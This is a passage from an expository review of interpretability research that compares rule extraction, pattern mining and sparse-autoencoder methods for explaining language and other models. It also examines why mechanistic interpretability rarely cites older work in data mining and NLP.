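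To test whether the initial rules help, Sovrano and colleagues varied how the search divided and sampled the inputs:

| How the search divided the inputs | Good rules |
|---|---|
| By the initial rules | 399 |
| By similarity of the model's activations, without rules | 342 |
| By the initial rules, with randomly sampled inputs | 258 |
| By rules learned from shuffled outcomes | 124 |

False rules clearly made the search worse. Real rules improved it only modestly over a division that used no rules, so they are mostly useful for describing the channels at the end.

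The results also depended on the kind of ablation. When Sovrano and colleagues replaced channel values in Qwen2-7B with values that had occurred in real text instead of exact averages, the number of channels with any rule fell from 135 to 50. The gradient-based scores poorly predicted the effects of ablation. Of the 50 highest-scoring channels, 37 were in layer 27 and none were in layers 3 and 4, where 42 of the 50 strongest ablation effects occurred. A stricter shortlist could therefore have excluded most of the important channels. On a third task, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the search found reliable channels only when they were also ablated while the model read the prompt.

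### Rewriting an attention head

MechaRule's rules describe when a part of the model matters but not how the model computes anything. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) instead derives rules from the weights of attention heads. Researchers usually describe a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature by looking at texts that activate it, which can miss whatever keeps it inactive.

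At each position in a text, an attention head gives every position so far a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted average of information from those positions. Friedman and colleagues express both the input and the output of a head as SAE features. A feature at the current position is a query feature (q), and a feature at a position the head can attend to is a key feature (k). For one output feature, the computation becomes

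attention from t to i ∝ exp( Σ f_q(t) · f_k(i) · A(q, k) )

activation at t = ReLU( Σ attention from t to i · f_k(i) · V(k) )

where t is the current position, i is any position up to t, and f is a feature's strength. The first sum covers all pairs of features, and the second covers all positions and key features. A(q, k) measures how strongly q draws attention to k, and V(k) measures how much k contributes to the output feature. Both numbers follow directly from the weights of the head and the SAEs. Apart from what the SAEs fail to reconstruct, this is the head's own computation in different terms.

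Three kinds of rule follow from it.

**Skip-gram rules** have the form "k … q → output feature" and arise when A(q, k) is high and V(k) is positive. For one output feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, V is highest for the word "If" (0.139). The queries that attend most to "If" are "then" (A = 0.132) and "Then" (A = 0.089). This gives the rule "If … then", meaning that the feature is active on "then" when "If" occurs earlier, as in "If you want to take the risk, then". This pair explains most of the feature's activity.

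**Absence rules** describe what keeps a feature inactive. Another feature is active on "com" after "://", so it seems to detect web addresses. But "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" than to "://" (0.097 against 0.079), and V is −0.007 for "twitter" and 0.119 for "://". If all three features have a strength of 10 and no other word receives attention, the activation without "twitter" is 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. With "twitter", which takes 86% of the attention, the activation falls to 0.11, mostly because "://" receives less attention. Someone who looks only at texts that activate the feature is unlikely to notice this exception.

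**Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. If the first token of a text and each occurrence of "games" share the attention equally, one occurrence gets half, two together get two thirds, and three get three quarters. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

### How well the rules fit GPT-2 small

The input SAE has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 key features with the highest V and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest A. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient measured on sample texts. The highest-ranked pairs, joined by OR, form the description of the output feature.

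They tested skip-gram rules on 100 features from each of the model's 144 heads. The rules had to separate the texts that activate a feature most strongly from an equal number of random texts that do not activate it. About 100 pairs approximated most features well. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was generally lower in higher layers, even though the rules there needed more pairs.

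The test is fairly easy, because always predicting "active" gives an F1 score of 0.67 and random texts seldom resemble the ones that activate a feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours recall over precision. They also set precision to 1 for rules that never predict "active".

The rules are also harder to read in higher layers. The first layer's input features correspond to words, so its rules refer directly to the text. Features in later layers need their own descriptions, and semantic regexes, the formal language from Boggust and colleagues, might provide them. Friedman and colleagues suspect that the SAE features themselves are part of the problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for query and key features without an SAE or any training.

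Absence rules appear to be common. Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor, such as "twitter" above, for over a quarter of features in the first layer and for a majority overall. But the criterion is easy to meet by chance, because any key feature counts if it has a negative V and draws more attention than the main key. If two key features draw more attention, and each is equally likely to have a negative or positive V, the chance of finding a distractor is 75%.

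The evidence from texts is therefore more important. Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and activations were lower on average in those texts. When Friedman and colleagues added copies of the distractor to the start of texts, the activation fell further with each copy. Any added word takes some attention, so comparing the distractor with neutral words would make this test stronger.

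### Two meanings of "rule"

| | MechaRule | Rules for attention features |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule predicts | When removing a channel changes the outcome | When an output feature is active |
| Conditions | Yes/no properties of the input and answer | Pairs of SAE features |
| Causal evidence | Ablation of each channel | The weights, plus changed inputs for absence rules |
| Number of rules | One for each channel, often with alternatives joined by OR | About 100 pairs for each output feature |
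| Main weaknesses | Channels that cancel out, and conditions missing from the list | Higher layers, and attention that depends on several pairs at once |

Friedman and colleagues' approach is decompositional, like M-of-N extraction and NeuroRule, because it derives rules from weights. MechaRule learns rules from examples, as pedagogical methods do, but its examples record the effects of ablations.

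Neither kind of rule fully explains a part of the model. A channel may have the same value on every input and matter only when the model is close to giving a different answer. Its MechaRule rule would then describe the difficult problems rather than what the channel detects. Friedman and colleagues used rules to describe how a head activates a feature, but they did not ablate these features to test whether the model uses them.

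### Does the pattern explosion return?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 features for each. At 100 pairs per feature, describing all the features would take 29 million pairs, and this covers only the attention heads of a small, early model.

Many of these pairs are nearly the same. For one feature related to cars, the list includes "vehicle … sober", "vehicles … sober", "truck … sober" and "vehicle … cruise". Friedman and colleagues score each pair separately, so including one pair does not make a similar one less likely to appear. ExplaiNN would search for a single rule that requires at least one of several items on each side, and accept it if it shortened the description.

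MechaRule returns far fewer rules. When it combines them, it keeps a rule only if the rule improves the whole combination, which is a simple form of pattern set selection. But it has no penalty for length, so even a tiny improvement justifies another rule. It also treats each channel separately. Because of overtopping, channels change many of the same outcomes, so their rules can be redundant too. Neither method uses description length.

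### Programs and short rules

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, reduced redundancy by sharing descriptions between heads. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends and had it write a Python program that predicts where the head attends from the text alone. Writing programs for 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. For each head, they chose the best program from all the programs written for its model. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own.

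Replacing a head with a program also provides a causal test. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16%, while programs of the wrong type increased it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5% to 10% of heads. Scores on question-answering tests also held up with 30% to 40% of heads replaced, but this is weaker evidence because, in GPT-2, removing the same heads worked almost as well until about half were gone. Many of these heads attend mainly to the first token and may contribute little to the model's output.

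Something similar to the pattern explosion also occurs when transformers are translated into RASP programs. For a four-layer model that finds the most common character in a string, Huang and colleagues derived an exact program with 16,201,616 lines and a simplified version with three.

Two other methods keep their rules short by allowing only a few conditions. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study language models fine-tuned to classify texts, for example by sentiment. They translate the model's activations into words, which need not occur in the text, and drop words below a minimum support. They rank the rest by how much more often each appears with one decision than with the other. Rules based on 16 words reproduced 88.8% of the models' decisions on average over six tasks, and rules based on a single word reproduced 76.7%. The rules also reproduced many of the models' mistakes,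 repeating 66% of the errors on 281 misclassified texts, compared with 51% for rules based on words in the text itself.

*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds rules for classifying texts by joining SAE features with AND, OR, NOT and "exactly one of these". The rules used 3.8 features on average and were correct 80.5% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 81.7% for a classifier that could use all 16,384 features of one layer. But the rules had the advantage of drawing on every layer and token, and their accuracy was only 74.0% when they were limited to the same layer and token as the classifier. The rules predict the correct label rather than the model's decision, so they do not explain how the model works.

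Both methods choose conditions by the difference between how often a condition holds in one class and how often it holds in the other. For two classes, this ranks conditions in the same order as the absolute value of weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc). Like ExplaiNN's search, this ranking can miss combinations because it considers conditions one at a time. Suppose two independent features are each active half the time, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is active. Both features then score zero. GateWatch's rules could express this combination, but its ranking would discard both features before the search for a rule began.

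## Using trained networks to discover knowledge about the world

A second purpose of rule extraction is to learn about the data from a network that has picked up regularities in them. Rules that predict the correct label, like GateWatch's, suit this purpose, which requires accuracy but not fidelity to the network.

### The case for neural networks in data mining

In their 1995 survey, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle hoped that extracted rules would help people form scientific theories. Many database researchers, however, thought neural networks unsuited to data mining. Lu and colleagues list three criticisms: training took too long, the rules were hidden in the network's structure and weights, and existing knowledge was hard to build in. They considered the second the most urgent, because people can check a rule only if it is written out. A written rule can also serve as a database query that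 retrieves the records it covers. Lu and colleagues replied that networks often made fewer errors than decision trees and handled noise well, and that NeuroRule could write out the rules.

Craven and Shavlik based their case on inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learning method favour one generalisation when many fit the examples. If a network's bias suits a problem better than a decision tree's, the network can find regularities that a tree program misses, and extraction can make them readable.

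They also described an algorithm, BBP, that avoids the need for extraction by learning a network with a single layer of weights. It adds one input at a time, concentrating on the examples that earlier inputs got wrong. BBP was 92.7% accurate at recognising promoters, compared with 90.6% for ordinary networks and 85.0% for C4.5, and it used 30 inputs instead of 57. Someone who only wanted to know about promoters therefore had little reason to extract rules from the larger network.

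### Known and unknown concepts

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces the same aim in mechanistic interpretability (MI) to Chris Olah, who in 2015 compared interpretability to a microscope for looking at data. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are especially good at this. The 2025 version of their paper had a more direct title, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts".

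They call a concept known if the researcher can name it in advance, as in "does this text mention dogs?", and unknown if it is the answer to the question, as in "what makes people click on a headline?". An unknown concept can be as ordinary as surprise, as long as the researcher did not know beforehand that it was the answer.

The weak results for SAEs concern known concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that used a language model's activations with classifiers that used SAE features on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE classifiers did no better, even with few examples, wrong labels or very unequal classes. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (not the team that studied neural chunks) tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them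 better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. After such results, Google DeepMind's MI team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to the information an SAE loses. Its features are calculated from the activations, so they cannot contain information the activations lack. This explanation is incomplete, because a classifier with few training examples might still do better with a small number of well-chosen features, though the tests with few examples did not show this advantage.

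Discovery differs from detection because the researcher needs a list of candidate ideas, and an SAE supplies one. The SAE's mistakes also matter less in discovery. If a feature misses half the texts about surprise, a surprise detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who gets the idea from the feature can then label the texts for surprise directly and test the idea without the SAE.

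The paper relies mainly on two successes. The first, HypotheSAEs, is a method for discovering things about the world by finding concepts that predict an outcome. The second is a discovery about a model, from work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic on how a language model completes a rhyme. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the next line, which suggests that it plans the rhyme, and interventions supported this.

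The distinction fits the results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of those results were known, and Peng and Movva also led the work on HypotheSAEs. Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs have begun to do well on some tasks with known concepts, and that researchers who care most about such tasks, for example steering a model, have less reason to invest in SAEs.

### HypotheSAEs

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) start with a set of texts and an outcome for each, such as restaurant reviews and their star ratings.

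1. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers.
2. **Train an SAE** on these lists. About a thousand features are enough, since they only have to cover one kind of text.
3. **Select.** Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most of their weights to zero. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
4. **Name.** Show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a concept that only the first ten contain. Repeat this to get three candidates, and keep the one that best matches the feature on 200 other examples.
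5. **Test.** Have GPT-4o-mini label held-out texts for each of the 20 concepts, and predict the outcome from these labels in a new regression. A concept passes if its weight is significant at 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

The last step is Webb's holdout test with a Bonferroni correction. Neither the SAE nor the embeddings play any part in it.

Selection and naming can each fail. Movva and colleagues measure how well a feature or concept predicts an outcome between 0 and 1 by its separation S, the difference between the average outcome with it and without it. They prove that

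S(concept) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ measures how badly the name fits. For a rare feature, δ is roughly 1 minus the precision or recall of the name, whichever is lower. Suppose headlines that activate a feature win 60% of comparisons and other headlines win 45%, so that S is 0.15. If the name has a precision and recall of 90%, its separation is at least about 0.05. At 80%, the inequality guarantees nothing. In the headline experiment, 14 of the 15 concepts that passed had a separation of 0.16 or less, so the inequality shows why accurate names matter but cannot replace the test on held-out texts.

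This procedure is a form of subgroup discovery in which the SAE supplies the vocabulary.

Movva and colleagues compared the method with BERTopic, which groups texts into topics; NLParam, which trains a small network and names its units; and HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from examples. The table shows how many of 20 concepts passed.

| Data and outcome | HypotheSAEs | NLParam | BERTopic | HypoGeniC |
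|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines: which of two got more clicks | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Restaurant reviews: star rating | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Speeches in Congress: speaker's party | 15 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Total out of 60 | 45 | 24 | 23 | 20 |
| Cost for the speeches | $1.29 | $69.92 | $0.19 | $11.02 |

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, for example, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. Most of the findings also added to earlier research. HypotheSAEs proposed 100 concepts for the speeches, of which 33 passed, and 28 of these still predicted the speaker's party after controlling for 300 phrases that an earlier study had identified as partisan.

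The count of 45 overstates how much the method found. Six of the 15 concepts for restaurant reviews concern bad service or rude staff. The regression tests only what each concept adds to the others, but with 10,000 held-out reviews even a small addition can be significant. A concept can also pass even if it is not much use by itself. The concept of economic growth passed, although speeches about it were only one percentage point more likely to be by Republicans than other speeches were. A pattern set method would penalize each concept for its length and might keep only one or two of those about service.

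The competing methods also relied on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Movva and colleagues argue that language models can consider only a few examples at a time, but this limit matters less for late-2026 models.

### Pairs of concepts in a dataset

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to itemset mining. They run each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record in a yes/no table which of about 61,500 labelled SAE features are active anywhere in the document. The reader need not be the model that wrote the documents. They then look for pairs of features that occur together more often than expected by chance. They drop pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because these are unsurprising.

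In a test of the search, ten artificial texts were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis, while others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The search recovered these combinations. A language model that read the texts directly found them in only some of ten runs, depending on the order of the texts. In real internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion.

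Among 1.9 billion possible pairs of features, some will occur together by chance. Jiang and colleagues score pairs by normalised pointwise mutual information, which reaches its maximum of 1 even when two features are active together in one document and nowhere else. For the pairs they found, they had a language model relabel some of the documents. Relabelling can reveal a wrong label, but it cannot show that a pair would occur together in new documents, because the relabelled ones come from the same dataset.

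### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for ideas that human players lack.

The method treats a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activation space. Before each move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. For a given position, the method takes the continuation AlphaZero prefers and several worse ones, then looks for a direction that involves few units and along which activations are higher in the preferred continuation at every step. For concepts about what a plan avoids, the method reverses the comparison.

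Schut and colleagues then keep only the concepts that are teachable and new. They test whether a concept is teachable by giving examples of it to another AI program that has not learned it and checking whether the program gets better at similar positions. They test whether a concept is new by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, and they keep it if the activations from AlphaZero's games capture it better than those from the grandmasters' games.

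Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrate the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would use a rook to attack the exposed king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. After the training, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often.

This study goes further than most interpretability studies because people learned something they could apply to new positions. But it is a before-and-after comparison of only four grandmasters, so it cannot separate the effect of the concepts from the effects of practice or general exposure to AlphaZero's style. The study also measured success by agreement with AlphaZero. A different strong chess program could independently judge whether the grandmasters' new moves were better.

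Human chess knowledge provides some independent support for using trained networks to learn about the world. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. It cannot have learned these concepts by imitating people, so they probably reflect the game itself.

### Motifs from a protein model

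Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 40,960 features on one such model, ESM2. They wanted to find motifs, short stretches of a protein with a particular function. Since a motif usually spans several neighbouring amino acids, they added a training penalty that favours features with similar activations at nearby positions.

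They compared the features with 270 motifs already known from laboratory experiments. For each motif, they took the feature that best separated positions inside it from positions outside. The median score was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary SAE, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Choosing the best of 40,960 features raises these scores. To limit this effect, Hou and colleagues left out motifs with fewer than 20 known positions. Even with 20 independent positions, the best of 40,960 random scores would reach about 0.77. This figure is lower for features that are usually zero, and higher when neighbouring positions have similar activations, which the new penalty encourages. Scoring the chosen features on data not used to choose them would remove this bias.

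In a second, stricter test, Hou and colleagues used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the stability of 412 protein domains. They selected 1,404 features on 70% of the domains and tested them on the rest, which had dissimilar sequences. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM2 alone over all the domains. Part of this gain comes from selecting features with these measurements, which ESM2 alone did not use. The experiments therefore support known motifs and stability predictions for new domains, but Hou and colleagues evaluated their redesigned proteins only by computer.

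### From the network to the world

In genetics, experiments can show whether a pattern in a network reflects a cause in living cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on Geneformer and scGPT, two models that had learned from gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched entries in biological databases, but the features reflected little about which genes regulate which others. Even in a control with several tissues, a test for such regulation succeeded for only 5 of 48 transcription factors.

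In a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated features and measured the effect on later ones. In 56.4% of cases, these effects correctly predicted whether suppressing one gene in real cells would raise or lower another gene's activity, compared with 50% for guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models had learned which genes are active together, not which ones control others. The causal effects that ablation found inside the network are weak evidence about causes in the cell.

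A pattern that someone finds through a network can thus have several origins, and each needs its own check:

| Possible origin of the pattern | Check |
|---|---|
| The SAE, the name of the feature or the network's training | Label the data for the concept directly and test again without the network |
| Chance | Use data that played no part in the search |
| The way the data were collected | Use data from another source or period, or compare within groups |
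| Something else that accompanies the concept | Run an experiment that changes only the concept |

The speeches in Congress show why the third check matters. The concept most strongly associated with Republicans was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", and two others concerned Senate hearings and the scheduling of votes. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers and so managed their business. The pattern passed the test on held-out speeches, but those came from the same Congress, and it might well reverse under Democratic control. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to look for concepts within groups, such as one period or one policy area.

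The headline data come closer to the fourth check, because the website randomly showed each reader one of several headlines for the same article. Apart from chance, any difference in clicks is therefore due to the headline. But surprise may not be the cause, since headlines that mention surprise may also be longer or more personal. Testing this would require writing pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise and showing them to readers at random.

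Even the first check can miss errors when one language model names the concept and a closely related one labels the data, because both may misunderstand a text in the same way. People can check a sample of the labels to look for such errors.

A concept that doesn't hold in the data may still accurately describe what the network learned. For example, the network that accepted "25.net" as an email address really had learned a false rule.

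## Why the research communities rarely cite each other

Papers in mechanistic interpretability (MI) seldom cite rule extraction or pattern mining, even where the methods are closely related. Reference lists show how wide this gap is, but the reasons for it are harder to establish because researchers rarely explain why they didn't cite something.

### The references in a 2026 survey

The survey by Barez and colleagues is a favourable test case because it has 27 authors and more than 500 references, and it aims to trace MI's foundations beyond the work that became prominent after 2020. The table counts its references to leading researchers in the two older fields.

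| Researcher | Known for | References in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews | Taxonomy of rule extraction | 0 |
| Towell | M-of-N rules from weights | 0 |
| Craven | TREPAN | 0 |
| Setiono | NeuroRule | 0 |
| Giles | Automata from recurrent networks | 2 |
| Omlin | Automata from recurrent networks | 1 (with Giles) |
| Rakesh Agrawal | Association rules | 0 |
| Fischer | ExplaiNN | 0 |
| Vreeken | Krimp and ExplaiNN | 0 |

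A search for "Agrawal" does find one entry, but it belongs to Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote a paper on jailbreaking.

Barez and colleagues count the two works by Giles and Omlin, from 1992 and 1996, as part of MI's history, although both predate the name. They see a resemblance to recent work on circuits in language models but do not trace this research further. Their references omit the method of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, which extracted automata from much larger networks, even though they include seven other works co-written by Yoav Goldberg.

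The survey cites nothing from a data mining conference or journal. The closest it comes is LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. The full LIME paper appeared in 2016 at KDD, the leading data mining conference, but the survey cites a short demonstration paper from a language-processing conference instead.

Rule extraction would have been relevant to at least one part of the survey. Barez and colleagues ask how to tell whether a stand-in for a network, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder, has learned the network's own mechanisms. Researchers who extracted trees and automata from networks faced the same question, but the survey's remedies come from recent work on causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple model responds to interventions as the network does.

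One survey cannot represent a whole field, but individual papers show the same gap in citations. La Rosa and Gilpin cite no work on subgroup discovery, and Katzy and colleagues cite none on itemset mining. One exception is the MechaRule paper, which opens with Agrawal's association rules. One of its three authors, Gabriele Dominici, also co-wrote the survey, so a missing reference does not prove that the authors were unaware of the work.

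### Citations in the other direction

Data miners who study neural networks do cite mechanistic interpretability research. Fischer and colleagues cite three papers by Chris Olah in their work on ExplaiNN, which relies on drawings of what a unit responds to. Olah had helped develop ways of making such drawings.

The difference may come from how researchers look for earlier work. Fischer and colleagues applied a known method to a new subject, so they needed the literature on neural networks. An MI researcher who records activations already works on networks and has no obvious reason to read papers about patterns in shopping data. This explanation is conjecture, and while it would account for the missing citations to Agrawal and Vreeken, it would not account for those to Towell or Craven, who also studied trained networks.

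### The charge of reinvention

In 2023, an AI safety researcher accused the field's interpretability community of reinventing, reframing and renaming ideas others had already developed. The critic described it as a small group that had close personal ties, shared an online forum and concentrated on a few approaches.

One of the critic's arguments came close to rule extraction. To explain a network by its circuits, a researcher has to propose a program that the network might be running and then test the proposal. Computer scientists have long tried to generate programs automatically from examples of their behaviour, and have found this very difficult for large problems. The critic therefore recommended symbolic methods, such as extracting decision trees from networks. Some of these seemed further along than MI towards MI's own goals, although they had not scaled up either. The recommended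 papers on extraction dated from 2018 to 2021 and did not include TREPAN, which had extracted trees in 1995, even though the critic had objected to narrow reading.

The critic's main example was entanglement. Deep learning researchers had used this word since 2012 for representations in which single units mix several properties of the input, and had developed many methods for separating those properties. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues called words with several meanings "polysemous" and described their embeddings as being in "superposition". In 2017, Olah and colleagues wrote about units that respond to unrelated features, which they called "polysemantic" in 2020. Their 2020 paper mentioned the work on entanglement only briefly and cited none of it. Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition discussed earlier research much more thoroughly.

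The example is only partly convincing, because superposition is a narrower idea than entanglement. Suppose two units have the activations x + y and x − y, where x and y are the strengths of two features. Both units are entangled, but we can still recover both features, because half the sum of the activations is x and half the difference is y. Now suppose three features share two units, with activations x + z and y + z. If both activations are 1, the input may contain z alone, or x and y together. Both inputs produce the same activations, though z alone is more likely if features are rare.

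Superposition refers only to the second case, in which there are more features than units. Earlier researchers had thus already observed that units mix features. The MI hypothesis adds a reason for the mixing and explains why methods for undoing it rely on sparsity. This addition also had forerunners. Simon Thorpe wrote in 1989 about codes that represent more concepts than they have units. Sparse coding, which MI researchers do cite, often uses more dictionary entries than dimensions.

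A paper may omit earlier work even when its contributors know about it. Yoshua Bengio was the first author of the 2012 work on entanglement and is a senior adviser on the 2026 survey, yet the survey does not cite that work.

### Replies to the charge

Other researchers objected to the charge. One argued that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable in itself. Another thought it was far too strong to call circuit research a reinvention of program synthesis, and pointed out that work on toy problems has often led to theories that solved real ones.

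Yet another thought it was not necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. The critic answered that they had personally found the differences in terminology confusing and limiting, and that researchers on entanglement had produced useful methods for building interpretable networks while the safety community had not. This is some evidence of harm, but it consists of one person's experience and a general judgment.

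The objector responded that it is normal in science for several groups to study the same topic with different terms and ways of thinking. A group's isolation is a fault only when it causes confusion or wastes effort. A list of similar concepts does not show that this has happened, because two groups that publish on the same concept seldom do the same technical work. Nobody can read everything, and a reference list does not show what influenced the authors.

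The objector was right to ask for specific papers that presented something as new when it already existed. The relationship between MI and language processing provides clearer examples than entanglement does.

### The split from language processing

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace how MI developed separately from a group of researchers who were already interpreting language models. This group worked in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and around 2016 it began publishing detailed studies of what networks learn about grammar. It held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at NLP conferences, and in 2020 the main NLP conference gave interpretability its own track. These researchers had examined attention patterns, single units and probes, and had debated whether a correlation between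 a unit and a grammatical property shows that the network uses the unit.

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) began in computer vision. Most interpretability research on images at the time used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision. Olah coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits from these maps. This approach was new in computer vision, but in 2021 the circuits researchers turned to language models, where, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, their goals and methods continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

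Many of the people who then joined MI came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They were often drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, internet forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the AI safety community opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know that this community existed.

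The split led to misplaced credit and to complaints that earlier work was being ignored. In a popular 2022 guide to MI, Neel Nanda credited activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different input to see how the output changes, to a paper from that year. Two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also counted the technique as MI but not the paper he credited, even though the paper used it. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a new paper on controlling language models ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Others posted that MI researchers were reinventing probing or rediscovering known results.

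The two groups have since moved closer. MI researchers publish at general machine learning conferences and invite NLP researchers to speak at their meetings. Many NLP researchers now call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this is partly because MI attracts students and grants. In 2024, however, MI researchers still rarely submitted papers to NLP conferences.

Much of this evidence, such as the dates of papers and the contents of guides, is public and easy to check. The complaints come from social media and from one side of the dispute, so they show that NLP researchers felt ignored, but not how often they were ignored.

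The history is also about MI's separation from NLP, not from data mining or rule extraction. NLP and MI researchers studied the same language models, often with the same techniques, whereas data miners mostly studied tables and rule extraction researchers mostly studied small classifiers. A cause that separated MI from NLP may also have separated it from these fields, but that needs its own evidence. The one direct link is automata theory, including the work of Weiss and colleagues, which Saphra and Wiegreffe mention as a traditional interest of NLP researchers and a small but growing one in MI. Methods for extracting automata could therefore reach MI through NLP.

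### Separate venues and vocabularies

Data mining, like NLP, has its own conferences and journals. Agrawal and colleagues presented association rules at a database conference, and Gionis and colleagues presented swap randomization at KDD. Researchers who follow only machine learning conferences would have missed both.

But some of the most relevant work appeared at conferences where MI researchers now publish. Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, and Weiss and colleagues' extraction method and ExplaiNN both appeared at ICML. Separate venues therefore cannot explain why the 2026 survey omits all three.

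Sharing a venue does not ensure that research communities pay attention to each other's work. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences. At the time, many machine learning researchers saw language as a mere application but treated results on images as part of the core of their field. Data mining may have had a similar status to language, but no comparable count supports this.

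Different vocabularies probably make the older work harder to find. In data mining, a feature is usually a table column chosen in advance, while in MI it is a property the network has learned to represent. A search for "circuits" and "features" in language models is unlikely to return papers about rules and itemsets. Yet shared words have not been enough to connect the two fields, since Geng and colleagues and Katzy and colleagues both write about mining patterns without discussing itemsets.

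### Old work, unfashionable work and advice to read less

Like most research fields, MI cites recent work more than old work. More than four-fifths of the references in the 2026 survey date from 2020 or later, as expected, since transformers date from 2017 and the name "mechanistic interpretability" from 2020.

The remaining references show that age alone does not decide what the survey includes. Twenty-nine of them date from before 2012:

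| Subject | References before 2012 |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding and dictionary learning | 11 |
| Other ways of breaking data into components | 6 |
| Neural networks | 8 |
| Other | 4 |

The oldest work Barez and colleagues cite is Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The last group of citations includes a 1977 paper on MYCIN, a medical expert system built from hand-written rules, so they were willing to cite old work. Age also cannot explain why Nanda's guide credited activation patching to the wrong paper, since the correct papers were only two years old.

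Another possible cause is that neural networks went out of fashion. During the 2000s, many machine learning researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, until the success of the image classifier AlexNet in 2012. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that rule extraction declined in the same period. Only two of the survey's fourteen references from 1997 to 2011 are mainly about neural networks: a paper on ReLU units and a set of lecture notes on sparse autoencoders. Its history of interpretability also skips from the recurrent networks of the 1990s to image classifiers in 2014.

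Such a gap could break the chain of citations by which researchers usually find older work. Someone who starts from a 2014 paper and follows its references backwards may never reach NeuroRule. The decline is well documented, but its effect on citations is conjecture. The gap also cannot explain the neglect of pattern mining, which flourished in those years. Swap randomization, Krimp and Webb's work on significant patterns all date from 2006 to 2010.

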